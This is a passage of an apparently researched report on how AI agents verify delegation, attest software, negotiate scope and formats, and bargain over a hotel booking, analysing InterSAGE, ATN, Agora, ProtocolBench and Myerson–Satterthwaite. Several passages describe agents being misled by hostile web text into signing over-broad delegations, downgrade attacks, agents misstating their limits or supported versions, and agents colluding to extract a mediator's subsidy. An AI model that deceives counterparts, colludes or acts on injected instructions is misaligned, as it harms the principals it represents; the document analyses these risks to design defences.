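1. *Signatures.* It verifies link 1 with the traveller's public key. Link 1 contains the assistant's public key, with which it verifies link 2.
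2. *Scope.* Link 1 allows the assistant to book one room for 14 November and to delegate that right once. Link 2 grants nothing beyond this, and the request stays within link 2.
3. *Dates.* Both links are valid at 9:20, and link 2 expires before link 1.
4. *Revocation.* Neither the traveller nor the assistant has withdrawn a link, and nobody has reported any of the keys stolen.
5. *Final subject.* The hotel's agent sends a random number, and the booking agent signs it together with the request. The key named in link 2 verifies this signature, so the caller is not someone who merely copied the chain.

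Suppose the booking agent also tries to cancel a reservation the traveller made earlier. If it adds "cancel bookings" to link 2 itself, the assistant's signature no longer matches and the first check fails. But the assistant might also sign a link that includes cancellation, perhaps because a misleading web page led it to. Both signatures would then be genuine, but the hotel's agent would still catch the problem in the second check, because the traveller never gave the assistant the right to cancel anything.

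Developers can easily leave out that check. Trujillo (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, warns that standard software for validating X.509 certificates does not examine these scopes. It would accept the assistant's over-broad link because the certificate itself is valid. A program that relies only on certificate validation therefore places no limit on what an agent can pass on.

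Some misuse passes all five checks. For example, the traveller may have told her assistant that her plans could change, but the booking agent reserves a non-refundable room. The keys, dates and scope are in order, so the hotel has no reason to refuse. If link 1 had required a refundable rate, the hotel's agent could have caught this. A delegation chain can enforce only the limits that the principal thought of and wrote in a form the counterpart can check. More limits reduce the possible damage, but they also reveal more about the traveller's plans and may rule out a room she would have liked.

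### Evidence about the software

*Attestation* is signed evidence about which software, model or hardware is running. Each kind covers a different part of an agent.

For the program itself, a build system can sign a statement that it produced a file with a certain hash from a certain version of the source code. Anyone who has reviewed the source can then check that the hotel's file came from it, but they still have to trust the build tools. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Chimalakonda and colleagues, 2026) cites Thompson's point in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that users of a program rely on the compilers and tools that produced it, which they cannot directly inspect. The same problem arises when several AI agents write software together, because one agent's mistaken assumption can become the next agent's input without a human reading it.

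Build attestation doesn't show that the hotel is running that file. A *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, can provide evidence that it is. The hardware hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with a protected key, usually together with a random number from the verifier so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and assume no attacker has broken the hardware. The signed hash shows which program started, but not what data it has read since.

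The language model is harder to attest to because it often runs on another company's servers. The hotel can then attest to the program that sends requests to the model, but only the model's provider can attest to the *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output.

Even a complete set of hashes would not predict how the agent behaves. A model with the same weights may bargain hard if the hotel tells it to maximise the price, and give way quickly if the hotel wants to fill empty rooms. A hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, would show that those instructions have not changed. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the guest's messages, the results from its tools and often some randomness in its choice of words. The hash also doesn't reveal the prompt, so the traveller's agent can't tell whether the prompt contains an instruction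 to mislead guests.

Similar hashes also do not indicate similar behaviour. If the hotel corrects a comma in its prompt, the hash changes completely, although the agent may act just as before. Changing one sentence so that the agent lies also produces a new hash, and the two hashes do not show which change was harmless.

Hashes are more useful as labels. If an independent tester has examined a particular combination of program, model and prompt, a matching hash shows that the results apply to the version now running. The tests provide the evidence about behaviour, but they can't cover every message a guest might send. A record of the agent's past dealings can add to that evidence, although the agent may behave differently when more money is at stake.

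### InterSAGE and its central registry

Two designs from 2026 combine several of these methods. In InterSAGE, Zou and colleagues add identity checks to protocols such as A2A and MCP without replacing them. A Global Agent Registry signs an *Agent Identity Card* for each agent:

AIC = Sign*ᵣ*(DID ‖ K ‖ S)

Here Sign*ᵣ* is the registry's signature, ‖ joins pieces of data, K is the agent's public key and S is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. The design thus combines decentralised identifiers with a central authority.

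Before signing, the registry checks who developed the agent, the hash of its code, who operates it and where it runs. The hotel's agent could be developed by a software company and operated by an employee who logged in through Google, and it could run in the hotel's cloud account. An attacker who steals the employee's login can't register different code under the software company's name, because that also requires the company's signature. But a Google login shows only that someone controls the account, so the registry would need further evidence that this person works for the hotel.

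InterSAGE also replaces self-written lists of skills with credentials. The company that runs the hotel's reservation system could sign a statement that the hotel's agent may use the system. The traveller's agent would verify the company's signature and check that the statement names the hotel's agent, that it is still valid, and that the required permissions are within S. The signed statement is stronger evidence than the hotel's own description, but it doesn't show that the agent handles bookings correctly.

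When two agents meet, they receive only the permissions that appear on both identity cards, and the responder can narrow these further. This rule is awkward for buying a service. If the traveller's agent may search and pay, and the hotel's agent may search and write reservations, they share only the permission to search. The hotel's agent would have to write the reservation under its own authority. An agent can create a "child" agent with equal or fewer permissions, and revoking the parent's card also revokes the child's. The child must stay within the same organisation's account, so the traveller's assistant could not delegate the booking to an outside travel agency this way.

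The identity exchange that Zou and colleagues describe is vulnerable to impersonation. Each agent chooses a random number, signs it and sends both to the other, but neither signs the number it receives. An impostor could contact the real hotel's agent under its own name, receive a signed number and forward it to the traveller's agent. The check would pass because the signature is genuine and the traveller's agent has not seen the number before. The agents then compute a shared secret from the two numbers and the two signatures, but the impostor has seen all four and can compute it too.

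To prevent this, each agent usually signs the other's number together with both names, and derives the secret from values that never travel over the network. Zou and colleagues state that single-use numbers make replay impossible, but they leave formal verification, performance tests and simulated attacks to later work. They also call this exchange "mutual attestation", although the signatures only show that each agent controls a key. The registry checks the code's hash when it issues the card, and the signed numbers add no evidence about which code is running. The hash covers the agent's own code, so the hotel could switch to a different model on a provider's servers without changing the hash.

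The whole design depends on the registry. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it must be highly available, that the theft of its root key would be catastrophic and that separate registries would need agreements to recognise each other's cards. They also say that InterSAGE is not designed to stop hostile text from leading an agent to misuse permissions it legitimately holds.

### The Internet-Draft on A2A trust

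Trujillo's design is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. It is an individual submission, so it is not a standard.

The draft deals mainly with agents that create other agents. An organisation keeps a registry of approved *templates*, each of which describes a type of agent, its maximum scope, the types of agent it may create and how long it may run. In Trujillo's example, an orchestrator that may read and write data for one hour creates a second agent that may only read data, for 15 minutes. The orchestrator's certificate must list the second agent's template, and the registry must confirm that the template is still approved. Both checks are necessary because the certificate can be out of date, and the registry entry alone does not show that this orchestrator may use the template. The second agent's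 scope must also lie within the orchestrator's.

If an agent cannot complete a check, for example because the registry is offline, it must refuse the request. This prevents an attacker from bypassing the checks by disabling the registry, but a technical fault can also stop legitimate bookings.

Organisations do not trust each other by default. One organisation can allow another to create agents from one of its templates, within a stated scope and for a limited time, and can withdraw this permission alone. This suits a hotel and a travel agency that work together regularly, but a first-time guest would not have such permission.

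The draft's version of 28 August 2026 also fixes a flaw in what its signatures cover. An organisation can adjust what an agent may do through a policy signed by two parties. Each new policy has a higher version number so that nobody can bring back an old one, but the previous version of the draft did not require the signatures to cover that number. An attacker without any keys could take an old policy, raise its number and present it as current, and both signatures would still be valid. Trujillo found this by building an implementation and attacking it. The August version of the draft requires the signatures to cover every field.

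The draft still has at least one inconsistency. It prohibits agents from holding certificates that let them issue further certificates, but its example names the orchestrator as the issuer of the second agent's certificate. The three implementations it lists all belong to the same GitHub account, and none comes from a team unconnected to Trujillo. Two of them follow the first version of the draft.

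### The cost of checking

Neither Zou and colleagues nor Trujillo reports how much time their checks add. Varshney did not time logins, but the 50 ms round-trip delay in his test allows a rough estimate for InterSAGE. If the two agents communicate directly, each makes a separate request to the registry, and they exchange one message in each direction. These three round trips would take 150 ms if done one after another, compared with 61 ms for the whole A2A handshake in Varshney's test. Opening new network connections to the registry would take additional time, while using stored identity cards would save time at the risk of missing a recent revocation.

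A signed A2A card should require less communication. A client needs no extra message if it already has the hotel's public key, and at least one more round trip if it has to download the key. Signed cards are also the only design described here that developers can already use through A2A's standard libraries. InterSAGE and Trujillo's design are still proposals.

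## Agreeing on scope and message format

After the hotel's agent has checked who is calling and on whose authority, the two agents must agree on a *scope*, meaning the actions, resources and limits that apply to the session, and on a message format for expressing it. They can take both from published definitions or work them out in conversation.

### Contract Net

In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith proposed the Contract Net protocol for handing out work in a network of computers. A computer with a task to give away acts as the manager, and the others can become its contractors. The procedure has four steps:

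1. *Announce.* The manager broadcasts a description of the task, together with who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. *Bid.* Each eligible computer compares the announcements it has received and bids for a task that suits it, describing its relevant abilities.
3. *Award.* The manager picks the best bid and tells the winner.
4. *Report.* The contractor sends back its results.

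A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts for bids. Varshney counts the announcement, bid and award as a form of capability discovery, since the manager learns from the bids who can do the work. A bid is also more current than an agent card, because the bidder writes it for the specific task.

Smith's computers all worked towards one goal. In his main example, a network of sensors tracked vehicles, and a sensor gained nothing by exaggerating what it could detect. A hotel could gain by exaggerating. If the traveller's agent announces that it wants a single room within ten minutes' walk of the station, a hotel 25 minutes away may bid anyway, and Contract Net has no step for checking the claim. Smith also gave all his computers a common language for tasks and bids, but agents that do not know each other may not agree on what counts as a single room.

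### Hello, offer, accept, receipt

Somoza (2026), in *Agent Trust Negotiation*, proposes a procedure for agents from different organisations that may never have met. Agent Trust Negotiation (ATN) runs after discovery and before the actual work, which the agents can do over A2A or MCP. Each agent publishes a *capability manifest*, a signed list of what it is willing to do, within which limits, and what it refuses to do. It can also present a delegation chain and an attestation. The agents then exchange four messages:

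1. *Hello.* The initiator lists the ATN versions it supports and the capabilities it wants, says for how long and for what purpose it wants them, and links to its documents.
2. *Offer.* The responder checks those documents, computes the overlap between the two sides' terms and returns it in full, with links to its own documents.
3. *Accept.* The initiator repeats the offered scope to show that it agrees.
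4. *Receipt.* The responder issues a record with both identities, the agreed scope, the hashes of both sides' documents and an expiry time.

Each message carries a signature, a single-use number and the time. If the initiator finds the offer unsuitable, it can send up to two counter-offers per session. The handshake may take at most four round trips and 30 seconds. Two counter-offers use all four round trips, because the hello, each counter-offer and the acceptance all need a reply. These limits stop an agent from tying up its counterpart with endless revisions.

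In the draft, both agents sign the receipt, but no message returns the initiator's signature to the responder. The responder still has the signed acceptance, which contains the same scope, but it cannot tell from the exchange whether the receipt arrived.

### The rule for computing the shared scope

ATN first checks that both agents use the same name for a capability and point to the same definition file with the same hash. If the hashes differ, ATN treats the capabilities as different, even if the names match. This check replaces Smith's assumption of a common language. Even correcting a typing error in the definition changes the hash, so two agents with different copies would then have no capability in common.

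For each capability that passes, the responder combines the two sides' terms field by field:

- For most lists, such as permitted actions or storage regions, it keeps only the entries that both sides have. If nothing remains, it drops the whole capability.
- For numeric limits, it takes the lower number.
- For levels of permission, it takes the stricter level.
- For preconditions, such as approval by a human, it keeps those of both sides.
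- If either agent's manifest refuses the capability, it drops the capability whatever the other fields contain.

In Somoza's worked example, the initiator wants to read data that the responder holds.

| Field | Initiator requests | Responder offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | read, list, search | read, list | read, list |
| Data | public and internal datasets | public datasets | public datasets |
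| Requests per minute | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Storage regions | US, EU, Asia-Pacific | US, EU | US, EU |
| Effects | read only | read only | read only |
| Calls to outside services | only listed ones | forbidden | forbidden |
| Maximum cost | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The result matches the responder's offer in every row because the responder was at least as strict on each point. If the initiator had accepted only EU storage, the region would have narrowed to the EU. If it had accepted only Asia-Pacific, the agents would have shared no region and lost the whole capability.

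The calculation needs no language model, and the same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor with both manifests can repeat it later. However, taking the lower number works for ceilings but not for minimum requirements. If the initiator needs 800 requests per minute to finish on time, 500 is useless, and the initiator has to notice this before it accepts. The rule also relies on agents publishing their limits. If the traveller's agent put $200 in its manifest as its maximum cost, the hotel's agent could read it before making an offer.

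Refusals have a similar problem. Somoza includes them so that others can hold an agent to a signed promise not to do something. But the rule does not distinguish between performing an action and asking for it. Suppose the traveller's agent sensibly refuses to write data to other companies' systems. If it then asks the hotel to record a booking under a capability for writing data, its own refusal removes that capability from the scope.

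ATN also lacks the shared definitions that the rule depends on. The draft proposes a public registry with seven initial capabilities, including reading data, executing a task and starting a payment, but marks all seven definitions as still to be determined. None of the capabilities is specific to hotel bookings. A hotel could publish its own definition, but the traveller's agent would have to adopt the same file before the two could agree on anything.

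### What the draft provides, and its status

By its own account, ATN produces evidence but does not enforce policy. An agent can sign a refusal to make financial transactions and then make one. The receipt and a record of the payment would show that the agent broke this commitment, which could support a legal claim or a decision to revoke its credentials. For high-stakes work such as payments, Somoza requires separate controls and suggests, for example, a program that checks each of the agent's outgoing requests against the agreed scope.

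Somoza estimates that a first handshake takes 500 to 1,500 ms, and a later one with stored documents 150 to 300 ms. These figures are a budget for implementers, not measurements. The listed components of a first handshake add up to only about 320 to 660 ms, and the draft does not explain the difference. Even the lower figure is several times what Varshney measured for an anonymous A2A handshake. After the handshake, ATN adds no time to individual requests, and a session can last from minutes to several days. ATN therefore suits long collaborations better than a single question about a room.

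Somoza is the draft's only author, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not adopted it. The draft expires on 30 November 2026. In late June 2026, its IETF page still listed the 29 May version as the latest, along with a prototype that demonstrates the handshake and the scope rule. Ben Schwartz, commenting on an earlier version on an IETF mailing list, found its separate chain of signatures much more complicated than ordinary web authentication and did not see the benefit. The current version still requires the extra signature so that an auditor can check a document long after the connection that delivered it has closed. This is an advantage over a web certificate only if someone later carries out the audit.

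### Negotiating a format in natural language

Agents built on language models can also discuss the format before they use it. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) introduced Agora for this purpose in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. Two agents start in natural language. If they expect to repeat the same kind of request, they write a *protocol document*, a plain-text description of the messages they will exchange. Each agent can then have its language model write a *routine*, a short program that handles these messages without calling the model again.

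Every Agora request contains the hash of a protocol document, a list of places to download it, and the message itself. For a message in natural language, the sender leaves the hash empty. A receiver that does not have the document downloads it and checks the hash. The receiver can then answer with a routine or its language model, or reject the protocol. If a routine fails, the agents can return to natural language.

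In one demonstration, an agent for a London tour company repeatedly asked another agent for weather forecasts. The tour agent proposed a request with a date and a location, and a reply with the temperature, precipitation and weather condition. The weather agent specified the date format, degrees Celsius, millimetres, and sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy as the permitted conditions. The tour agent agreed. The agents had settled the units, which are a common source of error, but they provided no value for fog and left the location as free text, so a request for "Springfield" would fit the format without identifying which city was meant.

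### When the negotiation pays for itself

Negotiating this format and writing the routines cost $0.043 in model fees, and an average exchange in natural language cost $0.020. Marro and colleagues list prices of $5 to $15 per million tokens for the two models involved, so the set-up used roughly 2,900 to 8,600 tokens, depending on how much of the text the models read and how much they wrote.

If *S* is the cost of the set-up, *c* the cost of an exchange in natural language and *r* the cost of an exchange with routines, the format pays for itself after *n* uses, where

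*n*(*c* − *r*) > *S*

Running a routine costs almost nothing, so *r* is close to zero and *n* must exceed the set-up cost divided by the saving per use, $0.043 / $0.020 = 2.15. The format therefore pays off on the third use, or on the fifth if only one agent uses a routine and this halves the saving. Models have become cheaper since 2024, but the result depends only on the ratio of these two amounts, so it holds if both have fallen by the same proportion.

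A traveller who books one room at one hotel never reaches the third use, but her agent could still benefit from finding a protocol document that other guests' agents had already negotiated with the hotel. Marro and colleagues tested such sharing in a network of 100 agents, where 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 service agents. The total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone. With documents shared, negotiation accounted for only 6% of the Agora total, while checking whether an existing protocol was suitable accounted for 22%.

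The experiment's design favoured Agora. A few assistants sent far more requests than the others, each assistant had at most three types of task, and every task needed only one exchange. Agents with more varied or longer tasks would have fewer chances to reuse a format.

### The Agent Network Protocol

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) combines this kind of negotiation with proof of identity. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) places the negotiation in a middle layer, above one that identifies agents by decentralised identifiers and encrypts their messages, and below one that covers descriptions and discovery. In the middle layer, agents state their requirements and abilities in natural language and agree on details such as request formats, how to call an interface and how to handle sessions. They could also choose an existing standard at this stage, and *Security Threat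 Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) gives Agora as an example.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes negotiation in ANP as optional, since a caller can verify the other agent's identity, read its description and call a published interface directly. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), an ANP agent can offer structured interfaces, natural-language interfaces or both. The hotel could therefore publish a fixed interface for ordinary bookings and leave negotiation for unusual requests, such as a block of rooms for a wedding.

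### What ProtocolBench measured

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared A2A, ACP, ANP and Agora, using the same language model and tasks for each. In the first test, small teams of agents answered questions about documents. In the second, a coordinator passed 1,000 questions to four workers. In the third, the researchers arranged eight agents in a ring and shut down three every two minutes. The fourth used a medical question service to check five kinds of security protection.

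| Protocol | Average success score, document questions | Mean response time, 1,000 questions | Answer rate kept after shutdowns | Protections present, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 9.70 s | 98.9% | 3 |
| ACP | 5.25 | 9.66 s | 92.4% | 3 |
| ANP | 7.28 | 11.36 s | 87.0% | 5 |
| Agora | 6.27 | 13.14 s | 81.3% | 5 |

The table is weak evidence about negotiation, although it seems to show that flexible protocols are slower and more fragile. The researchers fixed the workflow for the document questions in advance, so the agents had no format to negotiate and the test could not show Agora's main advantage. They also used version 0.3.3 of the A2A library, which predates the first final version of A2A.

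The reason for the difference in speed is also unclear. Du and colleagues attribute Agora's slower responses to the extra work of selecting and checking a routine. Yet they also measured how long each protocol's software took to encode and decode a message, which with four workers was 4.0 ms for Agora and 0.13 ms for ACP. That difference accounts for about a thousandth of the 3.5-second gap. The fastest response took 0.5 seconds with Agora and 6.9 seconds with ACP, although both used the same model. The test software probably handled the queue differently for the two protocols, in ways that have little to do with message formats.

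The results after shutdowns need similar caution. The main text of *ProtocolBench* says that each protocol kept its own method of retrying failed messages, but the appendix says that the researchers switched these methods off and used a common one. The benchmark also includes a program that selects a protocol for each task. This program cut the recovery time from 8.00 to 6.55 seconds, but it had selected A2A, which took 8.00 seconds on its own, so the choice of protocol cannot explain the improvement.

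### Fixed definitions or free negotiation

Two agents that meet once usually spend less by using published definitions, because the design work is already done. Natural language also works for a single exchange and costs about two cents in the weather example. Negotiating a new format makes sense only when no published definition fits and the agents expect to use the new format at least three times.

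Free negotiation is more flexible. A traveller who needs a room with a hospital bed can explain this in a sentence, whereas a fixed booking format may have no field for it. But this flexibility depends on the models' judgement. When Du and colleagues gave their selection program written requirements, it chose the right protocol for 71% of tasks. In scenarios with five tasks, it got all five right only 10% of the time. Information about each protocol's past performance raised these figures to 82% and 25%. The test involved only four well-documented protocols, and each task had one correct answer, so choosing among formats that other agents have invented may be harder.

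Fixed definitions also make disputes easier to resolve. With ATN, an auditor can look up the definition, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the receipt. With Agora, the auditor can read the protocol document but must also establish what each agent's routine did with it, because the two models wrote their routines separately. The hash identifies the document the agents used only if nobody can create a collision, meaning a second document with the same hash. Agora's specification uses SHA-1, for which researchers demonstrated a collision in 2017, so a dishonest agent could prepare two matching documents and later produce the one that suits it. ATN uses SHA-256, for which nobody has published a collision.

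A hotel booking probably needs both approaches. The dates, price, currency and cancellation terms bind the two principals and are similar for every guest, so they belong in a fixed format. Requests about the view or the pillows can stay in natural language, because misunderstanding them would do little harm.

### Downgrade attacks

When two agents can choose between formats, an attacker can try to make them use a weaker option than the best one they both support. This is called a *downgrade attack*. The weaker option might be an old version with a known flaw, a connection without encryption or a format that leaves out an important check.

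Suppose both agents support versions 1 and 2 of ATN, and version 1 has a flaw. The initiator's hello lists both versions. An attacker who controls a server along the route removes version 2 from the list, so the responder receives only version 1 and selects it. Without further protection, neither agent would detect that the other supports version 2.

ATN requires the responder to copy the version list it received in the hello into its signed offer. If an attacker has removed an entry from that list, leaving only version 1, the initiator can see that the list in the offer differs from the one it sent, and stop. The attacker cannot restore the missing entry in the offer without invalidating the responder's signature. The hello is also signed, so a responder that checks that signature should notice the change even earlier.

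This defence works only if the attacker cannot forge the signature on the offer. If the flaw in version 1 lies in its signatures, the attacker can forge an offer containing the full list. The signed list also covers only versions of ATN. If the attacker blocks every ATN message and the initiator responds by switching to plain A2A, there is no signed offer to compare.

Downgrades can also affect the encrypted connection underneath. Du and colleagues tried to downgrade each protocol to weak encryption, outdated versions and unencrypted messages, and rated only ANP and Agora as protected. However, Agora's result partly reflects the strict encryption rules they had set for the test. An operator can also configure an A2A server to reject outdated encryption. Du and colleagues warn that even without an attacker, ANP's end-to-end encryption does not extend to the A2A side when a program translates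 messages between the two protocols.

A signed list does not protect against a counterpart that lies about what it supports. The hotel's agent may support version 2 but prefer version 1 because version 1 records less. It can copy the initiator's list correctly, sign it and select version 1. ATN's rules require it to choose the highest version that both agents support, but the initiator cannot see which versions the hotel's agent supports. Similarly, an Agora agent can reject every structured format until only natural language is left. "$180" may then be a binding offer or just an indication. The signatures are valid in both cases because nobody altered a message in transit.

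The traveller's agent can protect itself by setting a minimum before it makes contact. It might require version 2 and a structured price, and end the exchange if the hotel's agent does not offer both. This also excludes hotels that really do support only the older version, which leaves the traveller with fewer choices.

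## Bargaining over terms when each side has private information

Once the two agents share a format for prices, they still have to agree on a price. Suppose the hotel would accept $160 or more tonight, and the traveller's limit is $200. A deal would create $40 of gains for the two sides to share, but each agent has a reason to misstate its limit. If the hotel's agent claims that it can't go below $190, it may get $190. If the traveller's agent claims at the same time that she can't pay more than $180, each may believe the other and leave. The room then stays empty, although both sides wanted a deal.

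In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can solve this problem completely.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one item. The buyer's *value* is the most it would pay, and the seller's *cost* is the least it would accept. Each side knows its own number and knows only the range and probabilities of the other's. The theorem has three main conditions:

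- The value and the cost are independent of each other, and every number within each range is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal would benefit both, or that it wouldn't.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can have all four of the following properties:

1. *Efficiency.* The item changes hands whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.
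2. *Honesty.* Each side does best by reporting its true number if the other does the same.
3. *Voluntary participation.* Neither side expects to lose by taking part, even after it has learned its own number.
4. *No outside money.* The seller never receives more than the buyer pays.

Dropping the second property, so that agents may bluff as long as the right deals still happen, doesn't avoid the theorem. For any procedure in which agents bluff, a designer could build another in which they report honestly to a program that bluffs for them in the same way, with the same result. The theorem therefore covers haggling, auctions and every other message format, and a more intelligent agent can't escape it.

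The overlap is essential because if every hotel would accept $160 and every traveller would pay it, a fixed price of $160 would have all four properties.

### A sealed-bid auction between two agents

In a standard example of how large the loss can be, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a *sealed-bid double auction*, the buyer submits a bid and the seller submits an asking price, and neither sees the other's number first. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

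Here, each agent can do better by misstating its cost or value. If the seller asks slightly more than its cost, it gets a better price in every deal that still happens. It loses only the deals in which the bid was barely above its cost, which would have earned it almost nothing. The buyer has the same reason to bid below its value.

This auction has many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. In the linear one, wherever a trade is possible, the two sides choose

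bid = ⅔*v* + 1/12  and  asking price = ⅔*c* + ¼

The buyer and seller trade only if the bid is at least the asking price, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ ¼. They miss any deal with a smaller possible gain.

To find the total loss, let *d* = *v* − *c*. Positive values of *d* have density 1 − *d*, so if every beneficial deal happened, the average gain would be ∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 0 to 1, or 1/6. In the auction, the integral starts at ¼ and comes to 9/64. The agents realise (9/64) / (1/6) = 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. They miss 44% of the beneficial deals, but these are the least valuable.

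If room prices range from $100 to $300, a gap of ¼ is $50. The traveller's agent, which has a $200 limit, bids $183.33, and the hotel's agent, which has a $160 minimum, asks for $190. Neither has made a mistake, but they fail to agree on a deal that would have created $40 of gains.

### What a mediator or a subsidy changes

The two agents could report their limits in confidence to a trusted mediator. In the example, the mediator could approve a trade only if *v* − *c* is at least ¼ and set the price at (*v* + *c*)/3 + 1/6. The auction would have produced the same price, but honest reporting is now in each agent's interest because the mediator does the shading for both. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure without outside money realises more than 27/32 of the gains in this case. The mediator helps by steering both agents to this equilibrium when the auction also has worse ones,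 and by keeping their limits secret. But it must refuse the trade between the traveller and the hotel, even though it can see that both would gain. If it approved such trades, agents would start to misstate their limits again.

A subsidy can remove the remaining loss. The mediator approves every beneficial deal, charges the traveller the hotel's reported minimum of $160, pays the hotel the traveller's reported limit of $200, and covers the $40 difference. Neither agent can improve its own price by lying, because that price depends only on the other's report. With prices between $100 and $300, the subsidy averages $33 per meeting, including meetings that end without a deal. The two agents could also collude. If the traveller's agent reports $300 and the hotel's reports $100, the mediator pays out $200 more than it collects, and the agents can share that money.

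A travel platform could raise this money by charging both sides a membership fee before they know their limits for a particular night. Each side would still gain on average. The theorem does not rule this out, because its third property requires participation to be worthwhile for agents that already know their limits.

A simpler remedy is a fixed price in the middle of the range. It realises 75% of the gains in the uniform example, and neither side has a reason to lie because its report can't change the price. Competition also helps. As more buyers and sellers join a double auction, each agent has less influence on the price, and the loss from misstatement shrinks towards zero.

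### Alternating offers

Most haggling follows the *alternating-offers* protocol. One agent names a price. The other accepts it, rejects it and names its own, or leaves. They take turns until one of them accepts or leaves, or until they reach a limit on time or rounds. For the hotel room, the exchange might run as follows:

1. The hotel's agent offers the room at $220.
2. The traveller's agent rejects this and offers $150.
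3. The hotel's agent asks for $195. The traveller would already gain $5 by accepting.
4. Her agent offers $170. The hotel would now gain $10 by accepting.
5. The hotel's agent asks for $185, and the traveller's agent accepts.

The traveller gained $15 and the hotel $25. Every offer also revealed some private information. After the fourth step, the hotel's agent could be fairly sure that the traveller would pay at least $170.

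In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what perfectly rational agents would do if they knew each other's limits and delay was costly. Suppose a gain shrinks to a fraction δ of its value with every round of delay. The agent that opens receives this share of the total gain:

(1 − δ*ᵣ*) / (1 − δ*ₒ*δ*ᵣ*)

Here δ*ₒ* is the opening agent's fraction and δ*ᵣ* is the responding agent's. If both fractions are 0.9, the opener gets 52.6%. The hotel's agent would ask for $181.05, and the traveller's agent would accept at once. If it refused, it could get the larger share one round later, but the delay would reduce the value of that share to exactly what it can have now.

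Language models respond to patience in the direction Rubinstein's bargaining formula predicts, but less strongly. In one test in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the buyer's gain kept 90% of its value each round and the seller's kept 40%. Buyers received 75.5% of the total gain, and 37.4% when the two rates were swapped. The formula would give the buyer at least 84% in the first case and at most 16% in the second, whoever makes the first offer. The comparison is rough because the models had private information and the formula assumes none.

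When each side has private information, delay can also serve as a signal. A hotel with a high minimum price loses little by waiting, so it can refuse several offers to show that its minimum is high. The time wasted is part of the loss that is unavoidable under the theorem. Software agents can exchange dozens of offers in seconds, so repeated refusals cause little delay and are less convincing evidence of a high minimum. Designers therefore usually need to limit the number of rounds.

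### Monotonic concession and the Zeuthen rule

The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied a stricter procedure for software agents, the *monotonic concession protocol*. Both agents name a price at the same time. If either agent finds the other's price at least as good as its own, they have a deal. Otherwise, each agent can repeat its price or concede in the next round, but it can't take back an earlier concession. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends without a deal.

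These rules leave open who should concede. Rosenschein and Zlotkin used an answer that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed in 1930. Each agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is

risk = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from own proposal

An agent with a high number has little to lose if the talks fail. The agent with the lower number therefore concedes just enough to make the other agent's number lower than its own. The table shows this rule applied to the hotel room, with prices in steps of $5.

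| Round | Hotel asks | Traveller offers | Hotel's risk | Traveller's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $170 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Hotel |
| 2 | $185 | $170 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Traveller |
| 3 | $185 | $180 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Hotel |
| 4 | $180 | $180 | – | – | Deal |

In the first round, the hotel would gain $40 at its own price and $10 at the traveller's, so its risk is 30/40. The traveller would gain nothing at $200, so her risk is 1. The rule leads to the price that maximizes the product of the two gains, which here splits the $40 equally.

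But to compare the risks, each agent has to know the other's limit. If the hotel's agent convinces the traveller's agent that its minimum is $170, the same rule leads to $185. If it claims a minimum of $185 and the traveller's agent claims a maximum of $180, no price seems to suit both and the negotiation fails. The protocol regulates how the agents make concessions but gives them no incentive to be honest about their limits.

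### Accepting the first offer

Even perfectly rational agents would miss good deals under any of these rules. Language models also make mistakes that aren't mathematically inevitable, and better rules can prevent some of them. The experiments below used models released before 2026, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' assistant agents bought meals or contractors' services from businesses' agents. They ran each experiment five times. Depending on the model and the market, assistants accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which compared proposals most, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the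 time in one market.

Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first is worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering late, although the factor calculated from GPT-4.1's figures is only 4.5. It is less clear how much customers lose as a result. A related test of the order of search results used identical businesses, and if the proposals were identical too, a customer lost nothing when her agent took the first one.

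Another experiment in the same market suggests that the habit may harm customers. When Bansal and colleagues gave assistants 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early proposals.

A marketplace protocol can largely remove the advantage of speed by holding all proposals until a closing time, as Contract Net does with bids, and then showing them together in random order. This treats businesses more fairly, but the assistant could still choose badly. In the test of search results, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time.

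### Exceeding the budget

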